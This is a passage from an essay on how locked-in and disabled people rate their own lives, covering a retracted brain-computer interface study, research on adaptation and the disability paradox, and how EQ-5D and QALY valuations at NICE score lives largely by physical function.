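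In January 2017, researchers led by the neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer claimed to have asked such people. In their *PLOS Biology* paper, they claimed that four completely locked-in people could answer yes-no questions through a brain-computer interface. According to the press text, published by PsyPost as *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* (2017), the participants had reported being "happy". On the PLOS blog, Birbaumer hoped that more patients would now "decide for life" when they needed a ventilator.

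The method used near-infrared light, which passes through the skull, to track changes in blood flow. In the general procedure, as Birbaumer describes it in his 2024 review, patients hear statements that everyone knows to be true or false, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and think yes or no. Software learns to tell the two responses apart, and once it consistently gets more than 65 to 70 per cent right, the researchers move on to questions such as "Are you depressed?" They also ask the opposite question and repeat both on different days.

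These safeguards only work if the accuracy figures are sound. Software that guesses at random will get at least 14 out of 20 questions right about once in 17 sessions, so a team that reports only its good sessions could appear to show communication where there is none. Even if the true accuracy is 70 per cent, three answers in ten will be wrong. A single "yes" to "Are you happy?" is therefore weak evidence, although repeated answers would be stronger.

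Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, reanalysed the published data and could not reproduce the result, as he reported in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (Spüler, 2019). In the commentary *Thought-based interaction*, Scherer (2019) warned that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, can lead researchers to read too much into such data. According to a news report reprinted by Scientific American, an independent expert confirmed Spüler's findings for the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest research funder.

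DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* announced that a committee of inquiry found three cases of misrepresentation in the 2017 paper and a 2019 follow-up. The University of Tübingen also found misconduct. The journal's editors retracted the 2017 paper in December 2019, and their notice, *Retraction* (2019), records that the authors refused to sign it and stood by their data.

The paper remains retracted. Birbaumer sued the DFG, and the two sides settled in 2022. DFG (2022) then rejected press reports of his "rehabilitation". Under the settlement, his five-year ban on applying for funding ended on 1 January 2023, about 20 months early, and he accepted that the DFG had followed its own rules. The court made no final finding on the misconduct. The DFG investigated how the data were handled and expressly did not judge whether completely locked-in people can communicate, so neither the retraction nor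 the settlement shows that they cannot. But there is no sound evidence for the claim that these four people were happy.

### The 2022 implant

The better evidence comes from the man with ALS who learned to spell with electrodes in his brain. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, which Chaudhary and Birbaumer also co-wrote, appeared in *Nature Communications* in March 2022. The man used eye movements to agree to the operation while he still could, and a family judge approved it after visiting him.

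He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. Three of the authors judged which messages were intelligible. Many were about his care, such as the position of his head or gel for his eyes. He also asked to hear an album by the band Tool, ordered a beer for his feeding tube, told his four-year-old son that he loved him and invited him to watch a Disney film. His biggest wish, on day 462, was to have a new bed and join the next day's barbecue.

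These messages express preferences, plans and affection for his family, but none of the published messages includes a rating of his life. He could probably have given one. Just before his spelling sessions he matched a target tone correctly in 86.6 per cent of trials, with high tones for yes and low tones for no. An ACSA rating takes four yes-no answers. If his errors were independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would give the correct rating about 82 per cent of the time, and more repetitions would raise that figure.

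Birbaumer has since claimed that the man, when asked about his quality of life, says he likes living, loves his family and is not depressed. Birbaumer gives no scores, question wording or error rates for these answers. He also argues that asking such questions requires a close, trusting relationship with the family and that a "neutral-objective" attitude is counterproductive. Trust may well help a patient keep trying, but it also makes a grateful patient more likely to give the answer the researchers hope for. Birbaumer concedes that researchers have questioned only a few completely locked-in patients over an extended period.

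It is also uncertain how complete this man's paralysis was. Later analysis of his eye signals found small differences between "yes" and "no" answers that were detectable only over tens of trials. Doctors have no agreed definition separating complete from nearly complete paralysis, and in practice they go by whether anyone can still communicate with the patient.

Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), including Birbaumer, re-examined the same messages in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*. They were testing Birbaumer's older idea that goal-directed thinking fades when a person's wishes and intentions have no effect for a long time. If that were true, total paralysis might gradually remove the wishes that well-being questions are about. The man learned the new system after he had lost reliable eye control, and his messages refer to past events and future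 plans, so in his case those wishes had survived. But the team ran no standard cognitive tests and worked from the intelligible messages, which leaves the 63 days of failed attempts unexplained.

### Other people who cannot respond

Some people with severe brain injuries appear to be vegetative but can follow instructions in a brain scanner, such as imagining a game of tennis. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) describes a man whom doctors had presumed vegetative for 12 years. He answered questions by imagining one activity for yes and another for no. He correctly answered questions about his name and location, and indicated that he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television.

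Graham argues that nobody should presume such lives are not worth living, because healthy people are poor judges of severe disability and letting someone die is normally a serious harm. The burden of proof is therefore on those who would stop treatment. This rule is reasonable for life-and-death decisions, but it is not an estimate of how well these people are doing. Graham accepts that good ratings from other disabled people do not imply that these patients would give them too.

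In the surveys, the ability to communicate had the clearest link with people's ratings, and people with total locked-in syndrome have lost it entirely. High ratings from people who can still blink are therefore weak evidence about people with the total form.

Better evidence may come from people who receive implants earlier in the disease. *PLOS Biology*'s critics and Birbaumer's group agree that findings in this field need replication, and home systems now last long enough for researchers to repeat their questions. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes a person with late-stage ALS who used an implant independently at home for about seven years, and another who held conversations through one for more than eight months. Silvoni and colleagues point out that the second person could still move their eyes and neck, so that case is not evidence about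 total paralysis. But a patient who learned to use such a system early could give an ACSA rating every few months and, if the system kept working, continue after losing all eye movement.

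## Why do outsiders expect worse lives than disabled people report?

The gap between how locked-in people rate their lives and what outsiders expect also appears with far more common disabilities. Albrecht and Devlieger named this gap in *The disability paradox* (1999). They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

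Nearly half of the disabled people Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed did not report a good or excellent quality of life, which is easy to forget when reading about a "paradox". The interviews were semi-structured, covering set topics but letting people talk freely, so they are better for learning how people arrive at a judgement than for estimating how common it is. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with one's surroundings and the people in them. On this account, someone who loses the use of their legs can make up for it with, for example, a stronger marriage or a firmer faith.

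Becoming disabled may make people less happy than they were before, even if outsiders greatly underestimate how disabled people rate their lives. Whether disability reduces happiness and whether outsiders guess too low are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse.

### How wrong are the guesses?

The widest gap is in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), a survey of 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres. The researchers asked them to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury, and compared their answers with those of 128 people who had survived an injury high in the spine. Only 18 per cent of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 per cent of the survivors were. Seventeen per cent of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86 per cent of the survivors reported one.

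The comparison is not quite fair, but its biases would have to be enormous to account for a gap of about 70 percentage points. The survivors did not include anyone who had died of their injuries, and emergency staff mostly see people in the first hours, so they may have pictured patients at that stage. Their guesses could also influence treatment. Forty-one per cent of the staff thought that resuscitation after a severe spinal injury was too aggressive. According to Gerhart and Corbet, 45 per cent of the staff would want only pain relief if they were injured themselves, and 22 per cent would want every intervention needed to keep them alive.

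The gap is smaller for other conditions. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance in which kidney patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Graham writes that researchers have found the same pattern in conditions including cancer, stroke, arthritis, cerebral palsy and muscular dystrophy.

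Caregivers make the same mistake as other outsiders, so a lack of contact with disabled people can't be the whole explanation. In a study described in Undark, the neuroscientist Dorothée Lulé and her colleagues compared 89 people with ALS, 86 caregivers and 102 healthy people. The caregivers rated the patient they looked after, and the healthy people rated an imaginary patient. Both groups underestimated the patients' quality of life and overestimated their depression.

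An outsider's guess can also be too low even when the person's own rating isn't especially high. In *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, adults with Down syndrome rated their quality of life higher than other people rated it for them, but only seven of the studies clearly reported that their quality of life was good.

### Does becoming disabled make people less happy?

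*Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, is a widely cited early study. It compared 22 people who had won large lottery prizes with 22 people who had not, and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. It tested the theory that people judge their circumstances against what they are used to, so the effects of good and bad fortune both fade with time. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in ordinary events. Replication Index (2026) points out that the winners were slightly happier, by an amount that could be due to chance. With only 22 winners, the study could easily have missed a real gain.

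On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed people rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, against 3.82 for the comparison group, although retellings often say they were about as happy as everyone else. Their average was still above the middle of the scale, so the injury seems to have made them considerably less happy without making most of them miserable.

Riis and colleagues ran a more careful test on people receiving haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood for about three hours, usually three times a week. They worried that patients might overstate how good their lives are when summing them up, perhaps to please the people who care for them, or because they remember the good moments best. So they gave 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education handheld computers that beeped at random times for a week. At each beep, participants rated their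 mood just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant).

The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The groups also did not differ significantly in how happy, depressed, frustrated or anxious they felt. Riis and colleagues concluded that the patients had largely, if not completely, adapted to their illness.

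That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The results are compatible with no difference, but also with patients' mood being about 0.3 points lower, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who felt worst may have been the most likely to refuse. Dialysis also takes away far fewer options than paralysis does, since many patients can work, exercise and go out between treatments.

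The best evidence on whether disability lowers happiness comes from household panels, which interview the same people year after year, including some before and after they become disabled. The psychologist Richard Lucas studied 679 people who became disabled in a German national panel, with interviews covering an average of about seven years before and seven years after. He also studied 272 people in a British national panel, with shorter records. Lucas found that life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards.

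The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed the British panel with a different statistical model and found more recovery. They estimated that people regained 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability. Researchers therefore disagree about how much people adapt, but even by the more optimistic estimate, at least half of the loss remained.

In a doctoral thesis, Poole (2022) followed working-age people in a later British panel from 2009 to 2018. Severe but short-term disabilities lowered life satisfaction by about half a point on a 7-point scale in the year they began. Severity had the largest influence on the change in well-being. Poole measured it by counting the areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulty, which is close to an option-based measure. Losing abilities therefore does predict a loss of well-being when researchers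 follow the same people through the change, even though ability is only weakly linked to well-being ratings among people who are already locked in.

The effect varies between people and depends on what researchers measure. Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, cite a German study in which life satisfaction fell more steeply for people who became disabled in youth or old age than for those disabled in mid-life. They also cite a Dutch study of older people with declining physical abilities, whose life satisfaction and freedom from depression often held up while their positive feelings did not.

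Panel results and the disability paradox are compatible. Suppose a woman rates her life at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, then has an accident and drops to 4.5. Over the next few years she regains 40 per cent of the loss, reaching 4.9. She is still above the midpoint of 4, and would probably tell an interviewer that her life is good. An outsider who expected her to be miserable would be wrong, but her answer would not prove that the accident had done her no harm.

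However, the panels provide little evidence about the most severe disabilities. Most people who report a disability in a national survey can still speak and move about, and someone who can only blink would struggle to stay in a panel. No one has followed a group of people from before a brainstem stroke into life with locked-in syndrome. In Poole's data, people who lost more ability tended to lose more well-being, so the average drop in well-being after such a stroke is probably larger than the panel averages, but how much of it people recover is unknown.

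### What could explain the gap?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap between outsiders' guesses and disabled people's ratings of their own lives. More than one may be true, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| People really do adapt | The same people's ratings fall after the disability begins and later rise, and so does their mood from hour to hour |
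| People use the scale differently | Ratings rise, but mood from hour to hour stays low |
| People's priorities change | They care less about activities they have lost and more about those they still have |
| Good surroundings protect people | Those with the same impairment do better if they have help, money and accessible places to go |
| Outsiders make mistakes | Their guesses are too low even compared with mood recorded through the day |

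### Do surroundings dissolve the paradox?

Some researchers deny that there is a paradox. Koch replied to Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) in *The illusion of paradox* (2000). According to Hashmi and colleagues, Koch suggested that social support, money, personal outlook and ways of coping could explain why some disabled people do well. If so, good ratings would puzzle only someone who assumed that an impairment determines how a life goes.

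Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the disability paradox*, tested this idea using data from 18,760 people in a Swiss telephone survey. They separated impairments, such as poor sight or constant weakness, from limitations on activity, such as being unable to dress, shop or use the telephone independently. Their method links two factors only if they remain associated after it accounts for all the others.

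Fellinghauer and colleagues found no direct link between people's impairments and how they rated their own health. The link was indirect, through social support, marriage, income, education and paid work, and then through limitations on activity, which were directly linked to health ratings. They imagine Tim, who uses a wheelchair but can do most of what he wants because his wife gives him plenty of support, and Bob, who may be limited in many parts of his life because he is isolated and can't find work because of his age. They conclude that the paradox "seems to dissolve" once such circumstances are considered.

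If health ratings depend on what people can do in their actual surroundings, a measure that counts those options will track the ratings better than one based only on the body. A measure that ignored Nancy would give Tim a badly wrong score. But the survey is limited evidence about quality of life. Its participants rated their general health, which is only one part of how a life is going. They answered only once, so the data can't show whether people became ill because they lost a job or lost the job because they were ill. And over 70 per cent had at least one "impairment", a category that included sleeping badly and lacking energy, so most were a long way from serious disability.

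Hashmi and colleagues argue, on different grounds, that the disability paradox "is not a paradox". They used yearly interviews from 2011 to 2021 with 3,724 Australians who reported a disability in 2011, and grouped them by how their quality-of-life scores changed. Thirty-three per cent had high scores throughout and 36.5 per cent had low ones, while the rest started in between and improved or got worse. People with high scores had fewer disabilities and more money. The chance of being in the low group rather than the high one was about a third as great for the richest fifth of households as for the poorest fifth. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that some disabled people simply fare better than others.

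Hashmi and colleagues' data don't show how people judge their own lives. The score they used, the SF-6D, draws on the SF-36 questionnaire, which asks about physical functioning, so a serious physical disability lowers it directly. Many people in the high group had also stopped being disabled. Based on the published counts, the high group reported no disability in about 42 per cent of yearly records, compared with about 7 per cent in the low group. The study starts after people became disabled, so it doesn't measure what they lost.

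Surroundings probably explain some of the good ratings, but the effect of help depends partly on how people perceive it. The psychologist Andrea Kübler told Undark that feeling supported is among the strongest predictors of well-being in locked-in patients, regardless of how much support they actually receive. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since contented people may also be more likely to feel supported.

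### Do people change, or only their answers?

In 1999, the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz defined response shift as having three parts. Suppose a keen cyclist becomes paralysed and, two years later, still rates her life at 8 out of 10. Her standards may have shifted, so that 8 now means "good for someone in my position" (recalibration). She may care less about cycling and more about her daughter (a change of values). Or she may have a new idea of what a good life is, perhaps one that depends more on company and less on independence (a change of concept).

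Recalibration would make her rating misleading, because her life could feel worse while the rating stayed the same. The other two changes alter what she wants from life, and by her own standards she may be doing as well as before. Philosophers dispute whether preferences that people form by adjusting to a loss are a good guide to their interests. Peter Ubel, one of Riis's co-authors, and two colleagues argued in 2010 for dropping the term "response shift" because it makes it harder to distinguish recalibration from true changes in quality of life.

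Graham reviews research showing that recalibration happens. People tend to rate their health by comparison with others their own age, and they answer differently when they know researchers are surveying them as patients. But Graham reports that recalibration can't be the main reason for the gap between patients and outsiders. The dialysis patients' answers fit this. Before the week of beeps, Riis and colleagues asked both groups to estimate their typical mood. The World Database of Happiness lists the averages as 0.78 for patients and 0.67 for healthy people. The patients' estimate was close to the 0.70 they later recorded, so they had hardly exaggerated.

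The healthy people had underestimated their own mood, which they recorded at 0.83. The patients' mood was therefore slightly better than the healthy people's in the estimates, but slightly worse in the responses to the beeps. Neither difference was significant, but surveys that compare patients' general answers with those of healthy people may make the patients look better off than they are. The beeps do not completely rule out recalibration either, because after three years on dialysis a person might call a mood "slightly pleasant" that they would once have called neutral.

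For *A Matter of Taste?*, Pols and Limburg (2015) interviewed 11 Dutch people with ALS who had a feeding tube or were considering one, and drew on notes about 28 others. They argue that the disability has become a "fact of life" for these people, so when asked about their quality of life, they look for things they still enjoy. A woman who could no longer get out of bed talked about the birthday party her three children had given her. Pols and Limburg therefore reject Albrecht and Devlieger's idea that people balance the good against the bad.

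Some of these patients had once judged their later lives from the outside. A man named Piet had said that he wouldn't want to go on if he needed a feeding tube, and he had never wanted to be in a wheelchair. Later he was asking his wife to push him so that they could go out together. Others lost interest in what they could no longer do. One patient's wife compared his indifference to food to giving up cycling, which people come to hate once it is too hard and then stop missing.

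Pols and Limburg found that a change of mind could also be a sensible response to new facts. Mr Jansen disliked the idea of a tube in his stomach wall until his choking became so bad that his family thought he was dying. He then began to look forward to the tube because it would end the choking. His values need not have changed. A healthy person who imagines the tube has no choking for it to relieve, and so sees only its drawbacks.

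This account rests on a few conversations and can't be the full explanation. People can't treat the disability as a given on the ACSA scale, yet most locked-in people in Bruno's survey rated their lives well on it. But the account fits the Polish ALS interviews, in which people scored higher on the SEIQoL than on the ACSA.

Pols and Limburg make an exception for symptoms such as nausea, fatigue and constant pain, which they think prevent people from enjoying anything else. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain when they interviewed 28 people four to six months after a stroke (*What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 2021). Eight rated their health as good or excellent despite significant disability, and seven rated it as fair or poor although they had little disability. The seven complained of pain, exhaustion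 and other illnesses. The eight had few symptoms, set themselves small goals, and felt supported by family and health workers.

Five of those eight people had moderate or severe anxiety on a standard questionnaire, despite their good ratings. The researchers also found no one with both a significant disability and poor self-rated health. Such people surely exist, so the sample probably missed some of the worst-off patients. We also can't tell from the study whether optimism improved people's ratings or a good recovery made them optimistic. Still, the symptoms matter for any measure based on options, because someone who pushes through pain may be able to do everything they did before and keep the same score, even though the pain makes their life much worse.

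### What do outsiders get wrong?

A popular explanation for outsiders' low guesses is the focusing illusion. When people imagine a disability, they think about what would change, such as the stairs they couldn't climb, and forget what would stay the same, such as their friends and favourite programmes, so they exaggerate its effect on their lives. Graham includes this among the likely causes. Riis and colleagues cite studies from 2001 and 2003 as evidence that it is a less plausible explanation for health conditions. The idea is easy to test by asking people to think about the unaffected parts of life before they guess. If their guesses stay just as low, they must be making some other mistake.

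Riis and colleagues found better support for the view that people underestimate adaptation. They asked the healthy participants to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year and to predict how much of the time they would spend in each mood. The participants predicted worse moods than the patients had recorded. The patients had reported their moods as they felt them, so the difference can't be explained by faulty memory or by patients summing up their lives too favorably. Healthy people's tendency to underestimate their own mood may also have contributed.

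Outsiders may also imagine becoming disabled when asked about being disabled. The first weeks after an injury bring shock, pain and uncertainty, and people who picture those weeks will give a low rating even if they know that things improve later. The emergency staff, who see little of their patients' lives after that, would be especially likely to do this. Asking people to imagine the fifth year after an injury instead of the first would show how much of the gap comes from this mistake.

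According to Riis and colleagues, the patients also misjudged how much kidney disease had affected their mood. They predicted that their mood would be much better if they had never had the disease, according to the British Psychological Society's summary of the study, but the healthy participants' mood was only slightly better than theirs. Riis and colleagues take this as a sign that patients don't realise how far they have adapted. But the study compared different people, and nobody had recorded the patients' mood before they fell ill. Given how much life satisfaction people lost in the panel studies, the patients may have been partly right.

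## What happens when health services score lives largely by function?

Health services can build outsiders' low expectations into their spending decisions. The NHS in England does this through the EQ-5D, the questionnaire on which three Swedish locked-in patients scored below zero. Patients answer five questions about their health, three of them about physical function, and a formula based on interviews with the general public turns the answers into one number. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are good value for the NHS, uses that number to calculate a treatment's benefit.

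### From five answers to one number

The five questions, or dimensions, cover mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, people choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. The older EQ-5D-3L has three levels.

The first two questions in EuroQol's *Health Questionnaire* (2009) ignore help and equipment. The first asks about problems in "walking about", so a man who drives his electric wheelchair to the pub is still "unable to walk about". The second asks about washing or dressing "myself", so having a partner who helps doesn't change the answer. The "usual activities" question is broader, since it includes family and leisure, and a locked-in woman who spends her days writing e-mails might report only slight problems. No question covers speech or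 communication, the ability most clearly linked to how locked-in people rate their own lives.

Researchers value the answers with a method called the time trade-off. They describe a health state to members of the public and ask whether they would rather live in it for ten years or live in full health for a shorter time, with death following in both cases. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the participant finds the two options equally good, as *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* explains, and then divides that time by ten. Someone who thinks six healthy years are as good as ten years in the state gives it a value of 0.6. Full health is 1 and death is 0.

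Some participants would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state. For them, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as all twenty. If the answer is four, the value is (4 − 10) ÷ 10, or −0.6. The value is negative because the participant considers the state worse than death and would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones.

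The EQ-5D-5L can describe 3,125 health states, too many to ask about, so participants value a selection and a statistical model estimates how much to deduct for each answer. The list of deductions is called a value set. The current UK value set, in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), is based on interviews with 1,200 adults and gives the worst state a value of −0.567. The questionnaire also asks patients to rate their own health from 0 to 100, but that rating isn't used to calculate the value.

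### The score of a paralysed person

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the previous UK value set, which the economist Paul Dolan published in 1997 and NICE relied on until August 2026. It starts at 1 and subtracts a fixed amount for each problem. The table shows the calculation for someone who cannot move, wash or do any usual activities, then adds moderate pain and anxiety.

| Answer | Deduction | Value so far |
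|---|---|---|
| Any problem at all | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| Confined to bed | 0.314 | 0.605 |
| Unable to wash or dress | 0.214 | 0.391 |
| Unable to do usual activities | 0.094 | 0.297 |
| At least one answer at the worst level | 0.269 | 0.028 |
| Moderate pain or discomfort | 0.123 | −0.095 |
| Moderate anxiety or depression | 0.071 | −0.166 |

Without pain or anxiety, the value is 0.028, so ten years of that life count for about as much as three and a half months in full health. With moderate pain and anxiety, the value falls below zero. With extreme pain and anxiety, it is −0.594, the lowest possible.

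Nobody who gives those three answers about function can score above 0.028, however much they enjoy their life. If neither reports any pain or anxiety, a locked-in man who rates his life at +5 on the ACSA scale because he loves his grandchildren gets the same 0.028 as one who rates his at −5.

But the result is sensitive to small choices. The old questionnaire had no mobility answer between "some problems in walking about" and "confined to bed", so neither describes someone who uses a wheelchair. Choosing the milder answer raises the value from 0.028 to 0.273.

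The choice of value set affects the score even more. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) produced a set for England that gives pain and anxiety the greatest weight. Under this set, the paralysed person scores 0.339 without pain or anxiety and 0.151 with moderate levels of both. The same person, giving equivalent answers, is therefore rated worse off than dead under the 1997 set but better off than dead under the 2018 set.

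In the current UK set, the total deduction for the worst state is 1.567. In both earlier sets, pain and anxiety make up about half of the deductions for the five dimensions. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, published by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, reports that pain still matters most in the new set, and that anxiety and usual activities have gained weight relative to mobility and self-care. If pain and anxiety still account for about half of the deductions, the paralysed person with neither scores roughly 0.22. If their share is between 40 and 60 per cent, the score is between 0.06 and 0.37.

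In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar (2026) applied the current value set to a national survey. The average adult scored 0.891, people with a long-standing illness that limited them averaged 0.686, and those who called their own health "very bad" averaged 0.243. A contented, pain-free locked-in person would therefore score about the same as the last group.

### The Swedish patients

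The Swedish patients' EQ-5D values were low mostly because the measure weights physical function heavily. But if Svernling and colleagues used the 1997 UK deductions, the worst answers about function would only lower the value to 0.028, so the three patients with negative scores must also have reported some pain, discomfort, anxiety or depression. Moderate anxiety on top of the worst answers about function would have been enough to make a score negative.

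The Swedish group did much better on other questionnaires. Yoshiki and colleagues report an average of 75 out of 100 for mental health on the RAND-36, a version of the SF-36, and they consider such scores similar to those of the general population in Wales. The group's ratings of their autonomy and participation were also reasonable compared with published scores from stroke patients. The study had ten participants and only four answered the EQ-5D, so one or two people may have been miserable despite the averages. But a group in which most people thought their lives worse than death would be unlikely to average 75 for mental health.

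### What the number does to spending

NICE multiplies the value of a health state by the time people spend in it to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.8 make 8 QALYs. It then divides a new treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs the treatment brings. In 2026 NICE raised the range it will normally pay per QALY from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000.

Suppose a drug would give ten more years of life to paralysed people who have no pain or anxiety. Valued at 0.028 each, those years are worth 0.28 QALYs, so NICE could justify spending £9,800 per person at its upper limit. At 0.867, the average for adults in England under the 1997 set, the same ten years would justify spending about £303,000. Under the current set, which gives the paralysed group a value of roughly 0.22, the figure for them rises to £77,000.

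NICE also gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, multiplying the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. Even with the larger multiplier, the £77,000 becomes about £131,000, less than half of what the average adult's ten years would justify. If the group's value were below zero, keeping them alive would reduce the total QALYs, which would count against the drug even if it were free. Committees start from this calculation, but no official simply reads off the result, because committees can use their judgement and NICE appraises treatments for a condition rather than deciding who gets care.

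A communication aid would also do badly, because even if it made someone's life much better, it could raise their EQ-5D value only through the answers on usual activities, pain and anxiety. In the 1997 value set, going from moderate anxiety to none adds 0.071, or 0.71 QALYs over ten years, which would justify spending about £25,000 at £35,000 per QALY.

### Whose valuation should count?

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) confirms that valuations should reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public. The usual argument is that the public pays for the NHS and anyone might one day need it. People who don't yet know which illness they will have are like people buying insurance. They have reason to care about both preventing strokes and looking after people who have had one, whereas a patient has a stake in one condition.

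One weakness of this argument is that interview participants aren't asked how to share out money. As OHE points out, they consider their own health, and people often answer differently when asked what the health service should do for everyone. For example, when asked about end-of-life care, many would put improving the quality of patients' remaining time ahead of extending it.

The best argument for using patients' valuations is that patients know what the condition is like, whereas the time trade-off bases its deductions on outsiders' overly gloomy guesses. Dolan himself came to doubt the method, and in 2008 he and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people's preferences between imagined health states are a poor guide to what living in them is like, and that economists should try to measure the experience more directly.

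Adopting patients' higher valuations would make prolonging their lives worth more, but it would have the awkward side effect of making it worth less to prevent or cure their condition. In the 1978 ratings, patients gave life on dialysis 0.56 and healthy people gave it 0.39. Keeping a patient alive on dialysis for ten more years is therefore worth 5.6 QALYs by the patients' rating and 3.9 by the public's. Preventing ten years of dialysis in someone who would otherwise be in full health is worth 4.4 QALYs by the patients' rating and 6.1 by the public's.

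The switch to the new UK value set is a real example of this. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions. Nearly all the health state values went up, most for people in the worst health. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 per cent for cancer drugs, which mainly extend life, but rose by 59 per cent for treatments that improved life without lengthening it, such as those for migraine and psoriasis. The new values still came from the public, but raising the scores of people in poor health made it harder to justify treating their symptoms.

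The 59 per cent figure rests on only 11 decisions, and NICE notes that most of those treatments brought very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could offset much of the change. NICE does not expect patients to lose much access. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, is less confident, citing a review of 71 past appraisals which found that patients could lose access to some medicines. He was writing for the drug industry's trade association, whose members would have to cut their prices.

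In a 2003 commentary, Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson argued that the case for using the public's or patients' values depends on why they disagree. The public's valuations would be mistaken if people failed to foresee adaptation, while recalibration would make patients' valuations misleading. A single number also can't work well for decisions about both prolonging life and prevention. Patients' answers seem the better guide to whether prolonging their lives is worthwhile, but they are a worse guide to the value of prevention, since people who have adapted may give too little weight to the bad early years.

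### Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people?

In its 2019 report *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*, the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, argued that QALYs undervalue treatments that extend disabled people's lives. It urged Congress to ban their use in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes. The example of the ten extra years illustrates this undervaluing. Both groups gain the same number of years from the same drug, but under the 1997 set the paralysed group's years justify about a thirtieth of the spending.

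Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014), in *Disability, discrimination and death*, defend taking disability into account when money is short. They discuss infants with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens all the muscles. On a ventilator, these children usually develop a version of locked-in syndrome. The authors assume that treatment would be good for the child, partly because locked-in adults report a good quality of life, and ask whether a health service may still refuse to pay.

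They argue that a health service may consider cost when choosing whom to treat. With a fixed budget, somebody must choose, and a choice is unjust only if it rests on something irrelevant, such as race. Cost is relevant because money spent on one very expensive treatment could have saved several other children. Tossing a coin between a patient who is cheap to treat and one who is expensive to treat would be no fairer, since more patients would die on average.

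This is a strong argument about cost, but it doesn't depend on giving disabled lives a low value. In an earlier editorial, Wilkinson used an estimate that ventilating such a child costs $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even if each year counted as a year in full health, the cost per QALY would be the same, well above NICE's limit. He arrived at about $900,000 per QALY by using a value of 0.11, from the low end of caregivers' reports about a broader group of patients with muscle diseases. Caregivers tend to underestimate how well patients are doing, so 0.11 is the weakest number in the calculation. If two children's treatments cost the same and worked equally well, only the value given to their lives would separate them, and the charge of discrimination would be much harder to answer.

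Defenders of QALYs can also reply that health services need a way to credit treatments that relieve pain or restore movement, and that disabled people have a lot to gain from such treatments. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, uses a second measure alongside QALYs for this reason. It counts every extra year of life equally, whatever the patient's disability, and still credits improvements in quality of life before those extra years begin. But a drug that gives people ten comfortable extra years gets no more credit for those years than one that gives them ten painful ones.

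### Law and official guidance

American law restricts QALYs more than British guidance does. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services forbade federally funded health programmes to deny or limit care using any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule did not cover measures used only to compare gains in quality of life.

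In Britain, NICE still bases its decisions on QALYs. It adopted the new value set on 27 August 2026 for all its standard analyses of treatments for adults, and it will not reopen old decisions solely because of the change. In its equality assessment, NICE found that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis might lose out, while people with cancer would probably gain. It concluded that the greater accuracy justified the change, and promised to brief its committees on the groups that might lose out.

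Committees may also accept other quality-of-life measures when there is evidence that the EQ-5D is not appropriate for a condition. A company with a treatment for locked-in syndrome could cite the Swedish results, although answers from four people would be weak evidence.

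## How does an AI objective measure a person's options?

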